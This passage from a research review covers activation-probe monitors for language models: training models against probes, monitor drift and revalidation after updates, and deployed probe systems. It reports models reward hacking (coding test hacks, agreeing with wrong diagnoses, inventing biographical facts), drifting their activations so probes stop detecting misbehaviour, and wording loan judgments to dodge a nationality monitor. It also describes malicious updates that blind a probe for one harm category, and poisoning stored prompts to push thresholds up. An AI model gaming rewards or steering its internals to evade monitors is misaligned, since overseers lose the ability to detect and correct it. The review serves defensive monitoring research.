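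These results conflict with the finding in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that a penalty adds no drift, but are consistent with its argument about gradients, which does not rule out indirect routes. The KL penalty may explain part of the difference, because Wong and colleagues used a weight of only 0.001, while *The Obfuscation Atlas* found honest training when the weight was high. The environments and probes also differed, so nobody can yet attribute the disagreement to a single cause.

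A low hacking rate is not enough to show that such training is safe, because the monitor can get worse even when no hacking appears. In one run, the probe had an unusually low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. No hacking appeared during the run, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But its recall on a fixed set of hacks from other runs had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it had become much worse at detecting any hacks that might appear later.

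### Why an accurate monitor may not be enough

Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with artificial ones that gave the correct answer except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random, where they gave the opposite. Random errors have no pattern that training can exploit. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. The researchers conclude that whether a monitor's errors follow a pattern matters more than how many it makes.

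The rewards show what a monitor has to achieve. A program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for running, and the penalty was 3. With a 90% accurate artificial monitor, a hack earned on average

3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

The model solved about 35% of problems when hacking began to spread, so an honest attempt earned

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

By the same calculation, hacking becomes the better choice when the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%. If training produces a kind of hack that the monitor always misses, the reward for that hack is 3.5, regardless of the monitor's average accuracy.

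But patterned errors are only part of the problem with the coding probe. Before training, it caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of other responses. At those rates, the average reward was already higher for a hack (about 1.97) than for an honest attempt (about 1.26). This wasn't apparent from the probe's 76% accuracy, which combined a low false positive rate with low recall. The artificial monitor with 70% accuracy caught 70% of hacks, so comparing the two by accuracy is unfair to the probe.

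A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs worked much better. It prevented hacking without measurable drift when the researchers repeated those runs. It also prevented hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but drift lowered its score by 0.32. A developer who trains a probe on examples from the exact environment may therefore stop hacking and still damage the probe.

Making the penalty stronger has a similar drawback. Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty early in training as a share of the other rewards. When this share was higher, fewer runs learned to hack (a correlation of −0.65), but the activations drifted further (a weaker correlation of −0.24). In the most extreme setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect responses.

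Dropping flagged responses avoids the drift but puts less pressure on the model to change. Even with a perfect monitor, this method failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack but left in failed attempts and correct solutions that also contained an attempt, so the model kept attempting hacks.

Training on easier problems made the model less likely to learn to hack, with or without a monitor. Without one, it learned to hack in every run on the hardest problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. This fits the example above, because an honest attempt gets more reward when it usually succeeds.

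The researchers then used easier problems and lower thresholds together for both kinds of monitor. They also dropped flagged responses for the probes and used a more capable judge for the language-model monitors. The table shows the change in hacking compared with unmonitored training.

| Environment | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −22.4 points | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | −9 points | −86.2 points |

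In the medical environment, hacking meant agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The probe reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the flaw, but it also lowered performance by 1.2 points. In a separate test, its low threshold flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of harmless responses. That many false alarms would make the threshold unusable for live monitoring, but training can still work when many good responses are discarded.

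In the biographies, hacking meant inventing facts to seem more detailed. Before training, the probe caught 68% of such cases in a test on existing examples, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The test had therefore overestimated how well the probe would recognise new cases.

These experiments used one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, and they involved flaws the researchers already understood. Larger models may behave differently, and developers often won't know which hack to test for.

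### Updating the probe during training

If activations move away from a frozen probe, a developer can keep refitting the probe as the activations change. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this with direct backpropagation. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, and the honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B.

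At each step, the model answered eight prompts of each kind, such as harmful and harmless requests. The researchers scored the answers with the probe and updated a LoRA adapter to lower the scores. A KL term in the loss, called a KL anchor, kept the model close to its original answers on ordinary instructions. The researchers then left the probe frozen, continued training it from its current weights, or replaced it with a new one trained from scratch. Both kinds of retraining used the original labelled examples, run through the updated model.

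With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models continued to give harmful answers. Their scores on an automatic harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40 in every case. The probe's scores for both harmful and harmless text had fallen below the threshold. The two groups remained separable, as in the constant shift described at the start.

Refitting the probes during training changed the model's behaviour, making harmful answers much less common. The versions the researchers selected kept at least 95% of their original general ability. Continuing to train the existing probes and training new ones from scratch gave similar results, so the important factor was that the probes matched the activations as they changed. The direction the probe used rotated by up to about 90° during training.

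The researchers measured honesty with the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that raised an alarm if any of them fired.

After the fine-tuning, the researchers trained new linear probes and measured their AUC on held-out examples to check whether the models could still be monitored.

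| Model | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

New probes worked about as well as those used before training, even though the training had passed gradients through the earlier probes. This is good evidence that the models still distinguished harmful from harmless text, but weaker evidence that a probe would detect the models' own future misbehaviour, because the test examples came from existing datasets. On MASK itself, probes had an AUC of only 0.73 before training, and new probes had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

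The models became less harmful, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often changed the subject or gave answers with no usable content, and many responses, especially from Mistral, were incoherent. The probe penalised harmful activations but didn't specify what a good answer should look like. The honesty training did not have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

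An earlier and smaller study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), also found that new probes remained accurate. It used probes to choose which responses a model should prefer, and this preserved the probes' accuracy better than using a separate text classifier. Training against several probes at once had little practical benefit because retraining a probe afterwards restored high accuracy.

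Another option is to calculate the penalty from a frozen copy of the original model. The score then depends only on the text, so changes in the trained model's activations cannot lower it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares this with training through the probe. With the frozen copy, the length of Llama's activation vectors stayed within 3% of the original, whereas training through the probe made them longer. Mistral still lost some monitoring accuracy in its final layers. The penalty also still influences the text. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores but were unhelpful.

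### Should developers train on a monitor at all?

The case against training a model against its monitor was familiar before most of these experiments. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers should train only on what a model produces, never on how it got there, because they need evidence of how it got there to discover when the training has gone wrong.

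MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, gives the argument in numbers. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer tries methods at random and keeps the first model that passes, the probability that it is aligned is

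(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If the developer trains each model to pass the test, and a small change in the weights is enough for any model to pass, then every model passes and the probability of alignment is back to 10%. Passing then provides no evidence of alignment, although the same test is informative when the developer uses it only to reject finished models.

If the test is held back from training, only 18% of models pass, so the developer must train between five and six on average to get one that does. Holding back a poor test also doesn't make it reliable. If 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the probability of alignment after a pass is about 2%. With tests of the original quality, passing a second independent test would raise that probability from 50% to 90%, but real tests may be wrong about the same models.

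The example also assumes that the developer picks each method without learning from earlier failures. In practice, developers use test results to decide what to try next, so they optimize for the test to some extent even if it is never part of the loss. MacDermott accepts this but argues that it causes much less overfitting than training on the test directly. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that no single rule fits every case, and that some measures of alignment are more useful for training and others for held-out testing.

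Nanda also objects to a general ban. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on text but forbid those based on activations. Training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward, so a probe only has to withstand enough pressure to make honest behaviour the easier option. The results with easier coding problems and the success of strong penalties in *The Obfuscation Atlas* support this.

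A reply to Nanda's post argues that if training goes wrong, a developer who trained on a model's answers can still look for problems in its written reasoning and then in its activations, but one who has already trained on the activations may have nothing left to check. The reply also predicts that companies will adopt any technique that appears to work, without first showing that an independent detector still works.

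Both sides therefore want a monitor that training has not affected, but they disagree about whether developers can count on having one. Nanda worries most about repeatedly refitting a probe during training, because this could eventually produce activations that no simple probe can read. If the probe stays frozen, a developer could probably train a new one afterwards. The 2026 results on updated probes are evidence against this worry, but those runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at each step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.

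Byrnes agrees that simply training language models on their own internals is almost certainly a bad idea, but allows that a different design might work. If one part of a system held its beliefs and another its desires, a monitor could read the beliefs while the resulting reward changed only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the monitor reads. Current language models have no such separation, and even with one, Byrnes expects that indirect ways around the monitor could remain.

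Keeping a second monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34%. These figures come from only three runs and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the judges shared many weaknesses. The probes at distant layers fared better, since their scores for a given text did not fall. But they were trained on the same examples as the penalised probe and could still miss the same kinds of text.

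## How can a monitor be checked and repaired after a change?

Revalidation means measuring whether a monitor still meets its required error rates after a change. The operator has to decide which changes require it, which monitors to test first, and what to do when one fails. Most of this takes little computing, but it also takes verified examples of the behaviour being monitored, which are much harder to get. For deception by a new model, there may be none.

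### What should trigger a check

Duan recommends revalidating monitors after any further training of the weights, and a quick spot check after quantization. Duan bases this advice on changes in AUC, whereas Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes at their original thresholds. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and froze both the probes and the thresholds. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor of the same size. They tested 16 of these updates, on models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

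In nine of the 18 tests, a base model was updated, usually into a chat model, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the other nine, usually one chat model replaced another, and the rate at least doubled in two and fell by about 95% in one. The kind of update may not explain the difference, because the chat models in the first group were also given plain text without their usual formatting.

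False positives rose most when Mistral-7B became a chat model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. None of the 18 monitors was stale by Duan's AUC criteria.

Later stages of post-training seem to disrupt monitors less than the first. In OLMo-2, the first stage raised false positives almost sixfold, and each of the next two raised them by about 5%. However, the input format also changed at the first stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probe directions in Olmo models. The directions from three post-training stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 with the base model's direction in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

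Operators still can't skip checking a monitor when they update from one chat model to the next. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's recall at its old threshold fell from 74% to 37%. Short fine-tuning runs also call for a check. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, though the damage was smaller after 100 or 400 steps. This result comes from a single training run.

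The list of triggers should include a new chat template or system prompt, since either changes the text the model processes. New hardware matters less. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor, the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

User inputs can change without notice, so the operator also needs to test the monitor on a regular schedule. An unexplained rise or fall in the alarm rate should prompt an extra test.

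### Which monitors to test first

An operator with many monitors may not have enough labelled cases or reviewers to test them all at once. Duan tried to predict which monitors would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. This included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes lay in the original activations. Duan used standard machine-learning methods to predict the change in AUC for each cell (one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe).

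For comparison, Duan used lookup tables that predict the average change seen in similar cells, such as those with the same monitor and layer. The table below gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the order was exactly right and 0 means no relation. For each row, Duan left one part of the data out of training and tested on it.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
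|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

When the operator can check only 30% of the cells, checking the ones the learned predictor rates as riskiest finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods do.

The gain was smallest for an unfamiliar model, where it fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. The comparison also slightly favours the learned predictors, because Duan compares the best of 16 combinations of method and inputs with the best of only eight lookup tables.

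A record of past failures may be nearly as useful. Of the cells with a big drop under either QLoRA or ordinary LoRA, about three quarters had a big drop under both. An operator could therefore start by checking the monitors that failed after the last fine-tuning.

These predictions concern AUC, so they may not identify monitors whose thresholds have shifted. Testing for a shift takes little compute, because one pass of 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model produces the activations for every probe at every layer. The operator can run this test on all monitors and rely on the ranking only to decide where to use labelled harmful cases. Duan describes prediction as a way to set priorities, not as a replacement for measurement.

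### Which cases to use

The test needs harmless cases from current use and verified harmful ones. Neither set should overlap with the data used to train the probe or the model, but overlap is easy to miss. Shire and Kim removed training examples whose prompt matched a test prompt, then found that 763 of their test items still appeared elsewhere in the conversations used for one fine-tuning run. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set also appeared in its official training set.

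The cases must also be independent, because ten attempts at one task carry less information than ten different tasks. Gao's AgentDojo test had 1,190 planned attempts but only 82 distinct cases with something for the monitor to check.

Checking results for each group separately can reveal problems that don't show up in the average. On AgentDojo, a text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but in 14.3% of those set in the Slack messaging program.

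A malicious update could exploit such averages. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower a probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt while leaving the model otherwise nearly unchanged. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts at the stronger setting cut recall by at least 10 points, but neither the AUC test nor a test of the false positive rate raised a warning. Checking the probe on a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category detected all three attempts. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks and did not try it against an attacker who knew about it.

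### What to measure

The operator should first measure false positives and recall at the threshold in use. AUC is a poor substitute because it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor could lose all its recall at false positive rates below 1%, and its AUC might fall by no more than 0.01.

Shire and Kim compared several tests on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

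| Test after the update | Damaged monitors found | Undamaged monitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUC criteria | 1.9% | 0% |
| Alarms counted on stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and spread of scores | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The estimated rate treats harmless scores as normally distributed. If they had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the false positive rate changes by a factor of

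[1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where τ is the threshold. Suppose harmless scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the false positive rate goes from 1% to 6.4%.

Changes in the mean and the spread both matter in practice. In 22 later tests where the rate moved noticeably, the change in the mean alone explained the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 41% of cases. Adding the change in spread raised that share to 77%.

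The operator should also compare the monitor's verdict on each case before and after the change. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful cases, a monitor newly misses 30 and newly catches 28. Recall falls by 0.2 points, although 58 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's tests of numerical noise, changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Comparing individual cases also shows whether the new misses share a feature, such as a language or a type of harm.

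Testing a monitor on the same cases before and after an update also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose it caught 360 of 400 harmful cases before the update and 345 of 400 after. If the tests used two separate samples, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. If both tests used the same 400 cases, and the monitor missed 20 cases it had caught before and caught 5 it had missed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 250.

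### How many cases are enough?

If a monitor raises no alarms on 300 independent harmless cases, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 1%, by the same formula used for setting a threshold.

A test this small would also reject many good monitors. A monitor with an actual false positive rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of raising no alarms on 300 cases. With 1,000 cases, the operator can allow up to four alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 1%. The same monitor would pass that test 82% of the time.

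For recall, let p̂ be the share of n harmful cases that the monitor caught. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Harmful cases caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

If a monitor catches 90 of the 100 cases it should flag, an operator still can't be confident that its recall is at least 85%. If the cases resemble each other, the uncertainty is larger than a standard confidence interval indicates.

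### Resetting the threshold

If the false positive rate has changed, the repair that takes the least work is to recalculate the threshold from the new model's scores on stored harmless prompts. Doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine of Shire and Kim's base-model tests.

Even after the false positive rate is restored, recall may be lower than before the update. In the Mistral example, the monitor caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update. At the same threshold, it caught 79% afterward, but only because it flagged many more prompts of all kinds. With the false positive rate back at 1%, recall was 35%.

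The stored prompts must not include harmful ones. A 1% threshold flags about ten of 1,000 stored prompts. If someone has slipped in ten harmful prompts and they score highest, the threshold is set above the scores of all the harmless prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Labelling mistakes could have the same effect if the mislabelled prompts score high enough.

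Resetting the threshold on live traffic instead of stored prompts is risky. An operator could choose a new threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before. But if harmful requests become more common, they make up more of the flagged share and the threshold rises. When they went from 1% to 5% of traffic in Shire and Kim's tests on one dataset, recall fell from 37–42% before the update to 21–23%.

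Many probes first standardise each entry of the activation by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Another plausible repair is to recalculate these values on the new model, but this can make the monitor worse if it is done with ordinary traffic. The training data are usually half harmful and half harmless, while traffic is almost entirely harmless. In the example with average scores of 0 and 3, the training average is 1.5. Subtracting the harmless average instead raises every score by 1.5, which increases false positives from 1% to 20%, even ignoring the change in spread. In Shire and Kim's tests, recalculating on ordinary traffic gave 5 to 24 times the intended false positive rate, while recalculating on balanced training data gave at most 1.7 times.

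### Realigning the activations

Resetting the threshold can't help if harmful and harmless scores have moved closer together. Realignment instead tries to undo the movement of the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through the old model M and the updated model M′, then fits a matrix A so that

Aφ_M′(x) ≈ φ_M(x).

The old probe h then gives the mapped activation Aφ_M′(x) the score h(Aφ_M′(x)). Maps between unrelated models use the same idea, but here the layers and vector lengths already match.

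Fitting the map requires each text's activations from both the old and new models, so an operator should save some activations before retiring the old model. For 1,000 texts and one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, these take up about 7 megabytes at two bytes per number. Bakker and Louizos's anchors don't require fitting a map, but they also need a fixed set of texts.

Duan tested realignment as the first in a series of repairs, to be followed if needed by adjusting the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and retraining fully. Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The more demanding steps were never needed, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they work. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs both made the probes much worse, so the correct pairing was essential.

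A cell counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or ended above 0.70. This standard is too low for deployment. In the example with normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to only 6% recall at 1% false positives. If a monitor's AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.856 and then regains half the loss, it reaches 0.92. Its recall at 1% false positives falls from 75% to 20% and recovers only to 37%.

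The repairs far exceeded the required standard. The personal-information monitor, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness monitor reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above its original 0.951. These figures are good evidence that realignment can restore ranking. But in the same example, an AUC of 0.855 gives only about 20% recall at 1% false positives, so even a complete repair may restore a monitor that was already too weak.

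Realignment often leaves the threshold wrong as well. Duan doesn't specify how to fit A, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge regression and Procrustes maps. They applied each in the 18 tests described above and in nine of their own fine-tuning runs. The AUC stayed acceptable throughout, as it had without any repair. The false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore measure the false positive rate again and probably reset the threshold.

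### Why a good fit does not show that the monitor works

Realignment uses no labels, so the operator can complete it without learning whether the repaired monitor detects anything. It can match activations closely on average and still lose the few directions the probe needs, as happened with the maps between different models.

Even a perfect match would not guarantee a correct score. If Aφ_M′(x) equals φ_M(x) for every text, the repaired monitor gives the same score that the old monitor would give on the old model. The operator wants this score if the property belongs to the text, such as whether a prompt asks for a weapon. If the property belongs to the model, the old score may be wrong for the new model. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to lie about a subject on which it used to be honest. A map that reproduces the old model's activations would then remove the difference the monitor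 needs to detect.

No method without labels can fully solve this. Two updates could produce the same activations on the unlabelled texts but differ in which texts lead to bad behaviour. Any such method would build the same monitor for both updates, and that monitor could be right for at most one of them.

Retraining on labelled examples from the new model avoids this problem and may be easier than training the original probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for true statements made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo-3 models than on the base models, regardless of the number of labels. The operator must still test the new probe on examples that weren't used to fit it.

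### When to withdraw a monitor

The operator should set the required error rates before testing and judge the monitor by the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. For example, a rule might require recall of at least 80% at no more than 1% false positives. Catching 90 of 100 harmful cases would meet the recall requirement, since the lower bound is 83%, but catching 18 of 20 would not, because the smaller sample gives a wider interval.

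Each time the operator repairs and retests a monitor, it gets another chance to pass by luck. If an inadequate monitor has a 5% chance of passing one test, five independent attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once. The final test therefore needs cases that the operator hasn't used to choose between repairs.

Too little data is also a reason not to rely on a monitor. In a test with browser agents, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, but needed at least 29 to guarantee a false positive rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Because there were too few cases, Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm. The monitor's AUC was still 0.874, and a careless report could have listed its false positive rate as zero.

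An operator who withdraws a monitor has to replace it, for example with a text classifier or by running the old probe on a copy of the old model. If the probe only decides which sessions go to a more expensive reviewer, the operator can send more sessions to that reviewer until the probe passes its checks.

### When no verified cases exist

All these tests of recall require examples of the behaviour. For a new model that might deceive its developers, there may be no examples that anyone can confidently label. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post, argues that probes only postpone the work of understanding a model. Developers can build a deception probe without knowing how the model works, but they may need that knowledge to validate the probe.

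Staged cases are the easiest substitute to produce. The operator instructs or pressures the new model to misbehave, using the same scenarios for each version so the results can be compared. But the labels don't carry over automatically, because a new model may tell the truth where the old one lied. Replaying the old model's lies would keep the labels but make the examples off-policy, meaning that the new model didn't generate them. According to the forum post, a probe may also detect the method used to provoke the behaviour, and that method would be absent in real use. The model may also recognise the test, a concern that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) raises about the company's own fixed tests.

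Labels can be more convincing when they come from written reasoning in which the model openly states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels all unspoken deception as honest. A detector that recognises only words about deception could then get a perfect score, and the test would not show whether a monitor works on unspoken deception, where activation monitors are most needed.

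Specially trained models give developers more control, because they choose the flaw. But the training also changes the activations, so a frozen probe may fail on such a model for reasons unrelated to deception. High scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison group of harmless models trained in similar ways. The models' answers may also differ in length, style or language, which can change the scores.

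It may also be unclear what the trained model has learned. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to judge loan applications on data that favoured some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons or only learned a habit of wording. If developers train a model to hide a belief, they also can no longer confirm the belief by asking the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says.

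Audits of real traffic avoid artificial scenarios. Reviewers examine a random sample of sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose there are 1,000,000 such sessions, reviewers check a random 5%, and they find 10 bad ones. The estimated number missed is

10 / 0.05 = 200.

Because reviewers found only 10 missed bad sessions, the 95% interval for the total missed is wide, from about 96 to 368. If the monitor had correctly flagged 300 other bad sessions, its estimated recall would be 300/(300 + 200) = 60%, with a range of about 45% to 76%. If reviewers had found none in the 50,000 sessions they checked, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor missed fewer than about 60 in total.

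Checking a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold than of those that scored lower would find more bad cases for the same effort. To estimate the total number of bad cases, the operator divides the number found in each score range by the share of that range checked, and adds the results. The sample must still include some of the lowest-scoring sessions, because a monitor that has failed completely may score bad sessions as very safe.

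These estimates include only the bad sessions that reviewers recognise. If reviewers overlook half of the bad sessions they read, the true number missed is about twice the estimate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond. That may reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but users can't object to a deception they haven't noticed. Smith and colleagues say that real behaviour is often harder to label than staged behaviour because it has more possible explanations. They also say that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings.

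Since the substitutes have different weaknesses, an operator can learn more by combining them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these ways of evaluating monitoring that includes activation probes: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system). If a probe does well on staged cases and specially trained models, and audits find few misses, the probe is probably useful against the kinds of misbehaviour that people can already recognise. Its recall on deception that leaves no visible trace remains unknown, and the operator should record it as unknown even if the false positive rate is well established.

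## How do developers use these monitors, and how much do they rely on them?

Several companies run activation monitors on real traffic, although some of the error rates are unknown. Anthropic and Google use probes to catch dangerous requests, and OpenAI uses them to watch AI agents inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both run the probe first, then have a slower and more expensive model examine the activity it flags.

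### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, meaning the user's messages together with the model's reply, while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

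z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Anthropic tried this for a month starting December 1, 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 exchanges flagged for refusal, so about 99% of the probe's alarms led only to some extra computing.

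Because the probe's false alarms do little harm, its threshold can be much looser than if it refused requests by itself. In the earlier example, where harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, a probe that flags 0.05% of harmless inputs catches 39% of harmful ones, and one that flags 5.5% catches 92%. A probe with the looser threshold also tolerates more drift. If an update lowers every harmful score by 1, recall falls from 92% to 66% at the loose threshold and from 39% to 10% at the strict one.

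A stale probe could weaken both stages here. As in the Gemini cascades, the second stage can't correct a case that the probe lets through. The probe's score also makes up more than half of the combined score for an escalated exchange. If an update lowered all the probe's scores by 2, that combined score would fall by 1.1, and the text classifier's score would have to be 2.4 higher to make up for it.

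The training method addresses a problem for any monitor that must act before a reply is finished. The labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's penalty by exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the average score over the last 16 tokens and the temperature τ is 1, and divide by the sum of these weights over the exchange. A token with an average score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm dominates the penalty for a harmless exchange.

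On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, although it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The text classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, and averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's gave better results than using either alone. The recorded attacks were at most 20,000 tokens long, so the test did not cover the very long inputs on which several of the Gemini probes failed.

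Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack four versions of its defences. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
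| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and certain. The gain in security over the first version is plausible but based on few cases. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of the last having no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two. It is more reassuring that nobody, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, found a way to make the model answer all eight questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would.

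### Probes against cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues collaborated with a Google group called Gemini Introspection, which they credit with adding probes to production versions of Gemini. The forum post *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares their research with Anthropic's. Google's probes use a single middle layer and read only the user's input, while Anthropic's use every layer and also read the reply. Google also studied the harder subject, cyberattacks.

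The post calls probes a practical, deployed part of the safety systems around leading models. It adds that both systems address misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model. This difference matters for validity because a misuse probe is much easier to retest after an update than a deception probe.

Reflection AI built its probe for the Beam model to run while the model serves users. Alfano and colleagues connected it to the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. With 64 users at once and one extra graphics processor for the probe, the probe slowed SGLang's text generation by only 0.6%.

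They also replayed attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had made against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the reply was counted as blocked. This is a favourable way to count, because an alarm near the end may come after the user has received most of the answer. The attackers also could not adapt to the probe, because their attacks were only replayed.

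The labels also make the test somewhat easier than real use. A language model judged each chunk of a session by working through a fixed set of policy questions, following both branches where it was unsure. A chunk got a label only if every remaining branch led to the same verdict. The measured recall of 93.1% therefore excludes the chunks that the judge found most ambiguous, and borderline requests are common in security work.

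### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's internal system looks for misaligned models and agents that act without authorisation. OpenAI described it in October 2026 as four automated layers, numbered from 0:

| Layer | What examines the activity |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that acts as reviewer |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
| 3 | An automated investigation |

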